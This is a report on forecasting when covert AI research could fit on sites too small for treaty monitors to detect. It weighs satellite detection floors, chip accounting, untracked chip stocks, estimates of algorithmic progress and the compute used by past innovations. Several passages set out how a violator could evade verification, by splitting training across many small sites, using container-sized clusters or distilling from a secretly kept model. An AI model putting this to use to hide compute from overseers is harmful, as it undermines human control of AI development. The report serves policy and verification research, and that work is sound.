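# Forecasting when covert AI research could run on too little compute to be detected

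## What the crossover is and what must be measured to forecast it

Modern AI systems are built on large collections of specialised chips, and most proposals for an international agreement to slow or halt AI development work by controlling those chips. The chips are expensive and come from very few factories. A building that holds tens of thousands of them uses enough electricity and sheds enough heat to stand out in satellite images. Such an agreement is enforceable only while serious AI research needs a building that size. Two trends are reducing the size needed: researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, and each generation of chips does more work per watt and per dollar. If both continue, a government or company could one day run a covert research effort (AI research hidden from the agreement's monitors and large enough to change the balance between the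 parties) at a site too small for anyone to find. The crossover is the point when this becomes possible.

### What an agreement would have to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a halt. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs, supervise medium-sized ones, and outlaw research that allows powerful AI to be trained with less compute. Every cluster of AI chips above a small size would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

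Monitors must then check both that declared computing does what its owners claim and that no undeclared computing exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats these as separate jobs. Declared sites could be monitored with many possible tools, including cameras, power meters, security features inside the chips and resident inspectors, but nearly all of them require knowing where the chips are. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of being caught, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Even flawless supervision of declared sites therefore achieves little if a rival can secretly run another one.

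### Operations, chips and megawatts

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, for example 10²⁴, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Speed is usually expressed relative to the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. The size of a site with mixed hardware, in H100e, is the total speed of its chips divided by that figure.

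Size and time trade off against each other:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in useful work × seconds

For their own estimates, Scher and colleagues assume a coarser 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the H100's speed, and a useful share of one half. The two adjustments cancel, leaving about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. At a fixed rate per chip, a violator who can wait longer can use a smaller site, so any compute requirement stated in H100e implies a deadline, even if none is stated.

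Training produces a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers over weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100) for training, but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. Research involves both, since researchers train many trial models and run the results. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. That would weaken the link between research and very large sites, which the whole approach depends on.

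The electricity needed to run a given number of chips depends on which equipment is counted. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW for the chips alone. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate a total of about 150 MW once the rest of the servers and the network switches are included, and the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis give more than 150 MW of data-centre capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a lower estimate of about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000. A working figure of 130 MW per 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kW per chip, is within this range. It applies only to the H100. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site built with them needs fewer megawatts for the same capacity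 in H100e.

| Site (H100e) | Power at 1.3 kW per chip | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 130 kW | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 21 kW | 7 days | 2 years |

The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. Under their draft, supervision of a training run begins at 10²² FLOP, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.

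### Why finding hidden chips is likely to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which part of enforcement fails as the compute requirement shrinks. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

They think it is feasible to keep monitored chips compliant at any scale. Inspectors watch each chip individually, and if doubts remain, they can cut the power to the whole building. If less compute is required, more actors can break the rules, which makes enforcement more expensive but not impossible.

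Tracking new chips is also fairly robust because the supply chain is unusually narrow. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors can follow chips from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production. Secret factories become more plausible as the compute requirement falls, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the computing site it supplied, so the search for computing sites would fail before the search for factories.

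Finding hidden chips is the task that depends on the size of the site, because monitors have to distinguish an undeclared site from everything around it. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size, while one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. As the site gets smaller, the number of innocent buildings that resemble it also grows, from hundreds or about a thousand to many thousands.

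For this ranking, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, the chips designed for data centres, and leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors. They also set aside legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspections well before physical limits do. Within this scope the argument is persuasive. It also implies that if tracking new chips works, none can reach hidden sites, so the search covers only chips bought before the agreement began. Barnett likewise expects existing chips to be considerably harder to track than new ones.

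### The two conditions

A covert effort needs a place to hide and chips to put there. The crossover therefore requires two things to be true at once:

1. The site is smaller than the detection floor, the smallest facility that a given set of monitoring methods finds reliably.
2. The untracked stock, meaning AI chips that no monitor can tie to a known owner and place, is large enough to fill it.

Suppose an effort needs 5,000 H100e and the detection floor is 10,000. The site could escape notice, but if monitors have accounted for all but 2,000 of the world's chips, the effort can't get enough of them. If instead a million chips are missing and the effort needs 50,000 in one building, it could get the chips, but monitors would detect the building.

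On present numbers, the supply of chips looks like the weaker barrier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those remaining chips would be spread among many holders worldwide, and a covert effort can use only what one party manages to gather. Still, Barnett is right that the absolute number matters more than the share. A regime that had located 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips would be missing about 200,000, twice his upper figure for training a leading model.

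The two conditions also diverge when an effort spreads over several sites, because concealment depends on the size of each site and supply depends on the total. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 and joined by distributed training, which trains one model across distant sites with limited communication between them. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide each piece, and that even a 30 percent cost penalty would not deter it. If they are right, a floor of 10,000 gives little protection against a 100,000-chip project, and detection depends almost entirely on chip accounting, which compares chips produced with chips located to bound how many are missing. This is their main reason for advising governments to prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres. A forecast based on single sites may therefore put the crossover too late.

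### Fixed and relative targets

How much compute an effort needs depends on its target. A fixed target is a set level of capability, such as a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. A relative target is defined by distance from the best known AI, such as staying no more than a year behind it, so it rises as that AI improves.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods, which explain why it matters whether a target is fixed or relative. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute each year, and the performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields more performance each year. The access effect lowers the compute needed to reach a fixed target. A relative target rises, because the leader benefits from the performance effect too, usually with far more chips. In an invented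 case where methods improve twofold a year, a capability that needs 100,000 H100e today needs 6,250 after four years, well under a floor of 10,000. But if keeping pace takes a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader still has a million H100e and uses the same methods, the requirement is still 100,000 after four years.

Which target applies depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Barnett worries about models that are catastrophically dangerous in themselves. The target is then fixed, because such a model is no safer when someone else has a better one. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a specific capability indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the newest capabilities, so that defenders can prepare before those capabilities spread. For that purpose, the relevant measure is a covert project's distance from the frontier. If the agreement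 imposes a complete halt, the best known AI stops improving and the relative target stops moving. The compute needed to reach it then falls as fast as covert researchers can improve their methods.

### The gap that exists already

Scher and colleagues set 16 H100e as the size above which a cluster must be in a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and drew roughly 21 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten, relying on a single open analysis, say satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100e, 625 times that threshold, but only if nobody is trying to hide them. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

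Scher and colleagues judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 chips because a cluster that small needs two years to reach the illegal level of training, and because few private individuals own that much hardware. For sites that are hard to find, they rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers, and they allow up to two years to register the smallest clusters. These tools should work well on a company or university in a country that wants to comply. But a government hiding its own project would file no report, and its rivals would have only supply records, foreign intelligence and people willing to talk.

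Whether the gap amounts to a crossover depends on what a violator could do inside it and on which training limit is being enforced. Under the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, concealment is already possible in principle, since a site of 1,000 H100e, a tenth of the satellite floor, could reach that total in 12 days. Scher and colleagues deliberately set this limit low, slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, where they did not expect danger from the methods of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with limits of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a site of 10,000 H100e would need to run continuously for more than three years.

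### What evidence bears on each quantity

| Quantity | Evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement in H100e | Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed; records of what past research used | Most data concern capabilities that some model has already reached |
| Compute requirement in megawatts and dollars | Trends in energy efficiency and price-performance | A covert effort may be stuck with older chips |
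| Detection floor | Tests on known sites; studies of what a facility gives away | Owners of known sites were seldom hiding them; intelligence agencies may see more than open researchers |
| Untracked stock | Production and sales records; estimates of smuggling | A chip missing from public records may be in a government's files |

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary the most, with those collected by Barnett ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. This evidence does not establish how large a covert effort must be at the outset to change the balance between the parties. That is partly a political judgement, so a forecast has to take it as an input. Baker and colleagues count AI work as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and Barnett's upper figure for training a leading model is 100,000. A range of 1,000 to 100,000 H100e, or 1.3 to 130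 MW, covers both. The satellite floor of 10,000 falls in the middle of this range, so an effort at the bottom already meets the concealment condition, while the requirement for one at the top must first fall more than tenfold.

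## Statistical estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress compounds. If better methods cut the compute needed for some capability by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = starting compute ÷ gᵗ

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 per year, it halves about every seven and a half months. At a factor of 10 per year it halves about every three and a half months, and at a factor of 60, about every two months. Published estimates span this range, and a few are below a factor of 3.

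Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why this rate is so hard to estimate. An estimate requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, stop being useful within a few years because models reach the top scores. Researchers therefore work with small data sets and fill the gaps with assumptions. Ho warns that relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold.

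### Fitting a scaling law to a decade of models

The most widely cited figure, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on three standard collections of text. Their measure of capability was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

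L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2023 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of effective compute, which is the algorithmic progress they wanted to measure.

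"Algorithmic progress in language models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, in its preferred version of the equation, that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× fall each year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The paper also tests about 90 variants of the equation. The ten that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would mean a fall of about 250× a year. With updated data, Ho now gives the range as 1.5× to 64× a year.

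The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false, as Ho concedes. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the fit suggests.

Ho and colleagues warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern technique, a caveat that applies directly to covert research. Their trend implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but they did not see a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. They also looked only at pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns to predict text, and left out post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions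 or reason step by step.

### Catch-up progress

A violator would use the best recipe available, not the average one. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, therefore looked at the model that used the least compute at each level of capability. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, separates two things that people call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best attainable capability for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires estimating what would have happened if someone had spent far more compute on older methods.

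Catch-up is likely to be quicker because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. They also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how the leader got there.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute against release date. Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line. Across these levels, the compute requirement fell by between 2× and about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher then weighted the rates by judgement and got an average of 57×, the source of the 60× in the title.

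The 60× figure depends heavily on a single level. At a score of 45, the line begins with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve that much in a week. Without this level, the weighted average drops from 57× to about 25×. The median is more stable. When a critic objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and another compute-inefficient model, Llama 3.1-405B, Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection.

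The slopes also depend on how long a period the data cover, which is only seven to nine months for scores from 30 to 45. The three levels with more than two years of data have slopes of 9×, 11× and 16×, but even those may be too steep. The data contain few weak early models, so GPT-4 is the first record-holder at levels far below its own score, even though it used more compute than those levels required. The method also favours underestimates of compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set the record.

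As a check, Scher compared two models from the same Chinese developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the compute requirement falls by a factor of at least 40 a year, though the comparison covers a short period and a hand-picked pair.

Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is that the compute requirement falls 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic still doubted the method but reached a similar estimate. Both forecast the smallest training run that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by September 2026. Scher predicted a twentyfold reduction in a year, while the critic predicted about thirteenfold and added that such benchmark comparisons overstate real catch-up. Both forecasts have now come due, and scoring them would test the trend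 on models that weren't used to fit it.

### Estimates between the extremes

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind took a middle route in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put scores from many benchmarks on a common scale and modelled a system's capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of its methods and data. To find k, which is how much capability extra compute buys when methods stay the same, they used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and convert its yearly rise into an equivalent saving in compute. The conversion divides by k and then takes an exponential, so a modest error in k becomes a large error in the yearly factor.

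Their main estimate was 6× a year, ranging from 2× to 50× depending on the model family. An alternative regression gave 20×. A version of the record-holder method gave a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×, but they considered it unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher replies that this method at least draws on more models than the 12 used to estimate k. Both criticisms are fair, and neither approach has enough data to settle the matter.

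Ho reviewed this literature and estimated that the compute requirement falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, for all training including post-training. He stresses that he is not confident in this figure. One cross-check, which compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with the older GPT models, suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad multiple-choice exam.

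The most recent pooled figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower still. It combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year (0.92 log points), with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli wanted to know how much work a fixed stock of chips can get out of existing models, so the figure is based mainly on the compute needed to run a model, with three training estimates as a cross-check. This makes it a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for a covert training run falls, but more useful for an effort that already has a capable model and mainly needs to run it.

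### Better data, and gains that appear only at scale

Ho finds a rate of 10× a year odd because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but are not very different in design. Ho's two suggested explanations are that much of the gain came from better training data and that some techniques save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Two teams have each examined one of these explanations with controlled experiments, which avoid comparing models from developers who differ in many ways at once.

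Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by 12×, and switching recipes cut it by 3.7×. Changing both cut it by about 15×, much less than the product of the two separate gains. That is 1.57× a year over the six years. The experiment covers only public recipes and text, and it excludes post-training and synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), so 1.57× a year is closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate.

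Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) study the role of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with small models, changing one component at a time to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate savings predicts 21.7×. Even after including other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than 100× of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

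They then found that the savings from most components do not grow with the size of the training run. The exception was the move from the LSTM, a neural network design common before 2017, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large run in 2023, the trend gives a saving of 352× for the move to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training text multiplies the saving by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. With the remaining innovations, the total saving is 3,360× over eleven years, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

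Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, then extrapolated their curves by four to five orders of magnitude. They note that the totals are sensitive to the fitted slope for LSTMs. The finding that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale is more secure than the totals, since other researchers had already observed it.

Scale dependence does not protect an agreement at the run sizes that matter today, because the "small" runs in these experiments are far smaller. A single H100 completes 10¹⁸ FLOP in 17 minutes at the working speed used earlier. The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a modest covert site could reach, is a million times larger and far beyond the point at which transformers show their advantage. Scale dependence does matter for forecasts. A forecast that divides the requirement by the same factor every year assumes that new methods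 save proportionally as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP as in one of 10²⁶. If the next important techniques resemble the transformer, the savings will shrink as the requirement falls, and the decline will slow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might shift to developing methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A covert project would have a strong incentive to do the same. Past progress came mostly from developers whose compute was growing quickly, so it gives little indication of how well this would work.

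### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Savings relative to an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | At most 1.5× at small scale |
| Tadepalli | Pooled running and training estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
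| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Patel and Han's narrow range, for example, is a single standard deviation and reflects noise in their experiment, but not uncertainty about whether the experiment resembles frontier research.

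Much of the spread comes from the choice between loss and benchmark scores. Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. Developers rarely care about it for its own sake, but they do choose training data and post-training methods that raise benchmark scores. Some of the resulting gain is real progress in useful skills, but the rest comes from preparation for the test or from test questions that leaked into the training data, which inflates the measured rate without making a covert project more dangerous. The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen for comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a hard target makes better methods look responsible for nearly all of the improvement, because older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

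Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which raises their scores but uses more compute per answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved performance as much as using about ten times the pre-training compute would have. Scher scores such models at their highest effort and counts only pre-training compute, so part of the apparent reduction is compute that moved from training to use. The shift also fell within Scher's two-year window, and extending a trend line from that period assumes that similar gains will continue, although developers can make this change only once.

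Ho and colleagues estimated progress across a population of models, while Scher followed the record-holders. The gap between an ordinary developer and the best one can be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that methods shared across the industry had improved efficiency by a total of 7.5× over the period it studied, while developers differed by as much as 61× in the compute they needed for the same capability. The paper concludes that a meaningful part of the gains is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people often assume. A covert team could therefore start far behind the record-holder, unless it had stolen the proprietary methods or hired people who knew them, in which case it would start level.

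Distillation is probably the most important difference for an agreement. Epoch AI's standard example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute. Anyone who has the larger model can make this saving, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train that model, and distillation alone does not make the smaller model better than the larger one. Scher includes distilled models, reasoning that developers will naturally use whatever models exist. That is reasonable for estimating how quickly known capabilities spread.

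Catch-up rates are a less reasonable guide for a covert project that wants to build something new. If the agreement aims to prevent a capability that no model yet has, there is no teacher model to copy, and these rates don't apply until some model has it. Access to existing capabilities can also vary. Anyone can learn from a model whose parameters are public, but a company can cut off users it distrusts, and a treaty could close the most capable systems to outsiders. A government that had secretly kept a copy of a leading model would have the full advantage of distillation. For a project without a suitable teacher, the slower estimates are the better guide, although most of them also reflect some distillation.

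The apparent agreement around threefold a year is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates describe different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares the estimate by Ho and colleagues with a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of 3× from price data. The first concerns the compute needed to reach a given loss, the second is an insider's impression of overall progress, and the third concerns the cost of running finished models.

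### The price of running a model

Price data are plentiful because companies publish what they charge. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a demanding science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, also cites. That is more than 80× a year, much faster than the average trend. An earlier survey, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, found declines of 9× to 900× a year,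 depending on the level of performance.

These prices fall partly because methods improve, but also because chips deliver more computation per dollar and competition reduces profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result was falling by 5× to 10× a year. When the analysis was limited to open models, which many firms can offer, and the effect of cheaper hardware was removed, the decline was about 3× a year. The 3× figure is the price-based estimate in the forum post's list and the main input to Tadepalli's pooled estimate.

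Models also need fewer tokens (words or parts of words) to reach an answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring 27% on a difficult mathematics benchmark took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model had a higher price per token.

None of this shows how much compute it takes to train the model. The cost of an answer depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the answer. Training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a developer can train a smaller model on more text with the same compute. If the developer halves the parameters and quadruples the training text, each word of output costs about half as much, but training compute doubles. Patel and Han report that frontier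 models train on up to 100 times more text than would be most efficient for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

Training compute can also fall while the cost of using a model rises. In Scher's comparison of Qwen models, the newer one took a tenth of the training compute but cost more to use, because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token. A 13-fold yearly fall in price could therefore accompany a slow fall in training compute, a fast one or even a rise. The price trend is relevant to a covert group that already has a capable model and wants to run many copies of it as researchers. The part of the price decline due to hardware helps such a group only if it can get new chips.

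### Three years at different rates

Take an effort that needs 100,000 H100e today, and assume that the whole requirement shrinks at one constant rate:

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 63,700 | 40,600 | 25,800 |
| 3× | 33,300 | 11,100 | 3,700 |
| 10× | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60× | 1,700 | 28 | 0.5 |

If the compute requirement falls 3× a year, the effort still needs a sizeable computing site after three years, though one below the 10,000 H100e floor for satellite detection. At 10× a year, it fits in a shipping container by then. At 60×, it needs only half a chip, which is past the point where Barnett thinks limits on compute would stop working altogether because someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

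The last figure is a reason to distrust the projection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the compute requirement fell 60× a year for three years, an equally capable model would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or five hours on one H100. That is enough to train a model of about 330 million parameters on a single pass through the 9 billion tokens of web text used for GPT-2 in 2019. Patel and Han trained models with about this much compute and tested them on relatively easy multiple-choice questions. No study has observed a model of that size coming close to matching DeepSeek's, though no theorem rules it out.

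The data behind the 60× figure don't justify compounding it over three years. Most of the steep trend lines cover less than a year, and they include the single jump to reasoning models. The savings from distillation depend on a supply of stronger teacher models, and techniques that help only in large runs lose their value as the run shrinks. For a three-year projection of capabilities that already exist, the 9× to 16× a year seen over Scher's longest periods is easier to defend. It leaves a requirement of roughly 25 to 140 chips, which is still small enough for Ho and colleagues' warning about very small models to apply. For a capability that nobody has reached, a rate near 3× a year is better supported, though the rate could be slower if the agreement also succeeds in restricting research.

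Every row of the table also leaves out the experiments that developers ran to find out how to build a model, because the training studies measure only the compute for one finished model. If discovering a method takes much more compute than applying it, the compute requirement for a research effort will fall more slowly than that for a training run.

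## Case records of how much compute past AI research used

Direct evidence of how much compute it takes to discover a method comes from what researchers have disclosed about their own compute use in papers describing their experiments, in company accounts and in a few complete project logs.

### Thirty-six innovations behind two open models

The broadest survey, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. The list includes the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, low-precision number formats and schemes for dividing a training run among many chips.

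For each innovation, Barnett worked from the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used to train every model in it, including ablations, which are comparison runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Barnett also estimated hardware capacity, the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The estimate for the transformer paper, for example, is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

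Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. Some of these nine still needed a large cluster. For example, PTD-P, a scheme for splitting a model across chips, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett found that a cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and that a cap on total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's governance team compared the same data with the limits in its draft agreement and found that about two-thirds of the innovations used less hardware than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP.

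The innovations that a cap of 8 H100s would have blocked are the ones a small covert site needs least. Nine entries are clearly above the cap. All are already public, and eight are techniques for fitting large models into memory or spreading them over many chips.

### Low so far, but rising

Barnett also found that research is using more compute each year. Among innovations that took a significant number of FLOP, total FLOP grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth. If the FLOP and hardware trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations with non-negligible FLOP will use about 10²⁴ FLOP.

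These findings move the crossover in opposite directions. If 8 H100s were enough for half of past innovations, a covert group could already do useful research at a site about a thousandth the size of the 10,000 H100e satellite floor. But if research needs twice as much hardware each year, a group confined to a small site will find fewer and fewer of the new methods, even as known capabilities take less compute to reproduce. If Barnett's hardware trend continued beyond 2028, the median innovation would require as much hardware as the satellite floor around 2031.

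Both findings are less firm than they sound. The result for 8 H100s covers only 23 innovations, all from 2023 or earlier, because the other 13, including all eight from 2024, have no hardware figure. The 2024 innovations do have FLOP estimates, with a median of about 1.2 × 10²³. At the working speed used earlier, 1,000 H100s would need a day and a half to do that much computation and 8 would need about six months, so a small group could still have done such work, but slowly.

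The growth trend has a different weakness because it measures how much compute researchers used rather than how much they needed. Total FLOP in the data rises with hardware capacity, as it would if researchers with larger clusters ran larger experiments because they could. Barnett expects researchers under a compute cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to innovations that take less compute to develop. The compute needed may therefore be growing more slowly than 2× a year, but the data don't show how much more slowly.

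### What published experiments leave out

Every innovation in Barnett's sample worked well enough for the developers of a leading model to adopt it. The totals leave out failed ideas, preliminary runs, post-training, the earlier research each paper built on, and anything closed laboratories kept secret. Barnett calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have used less.

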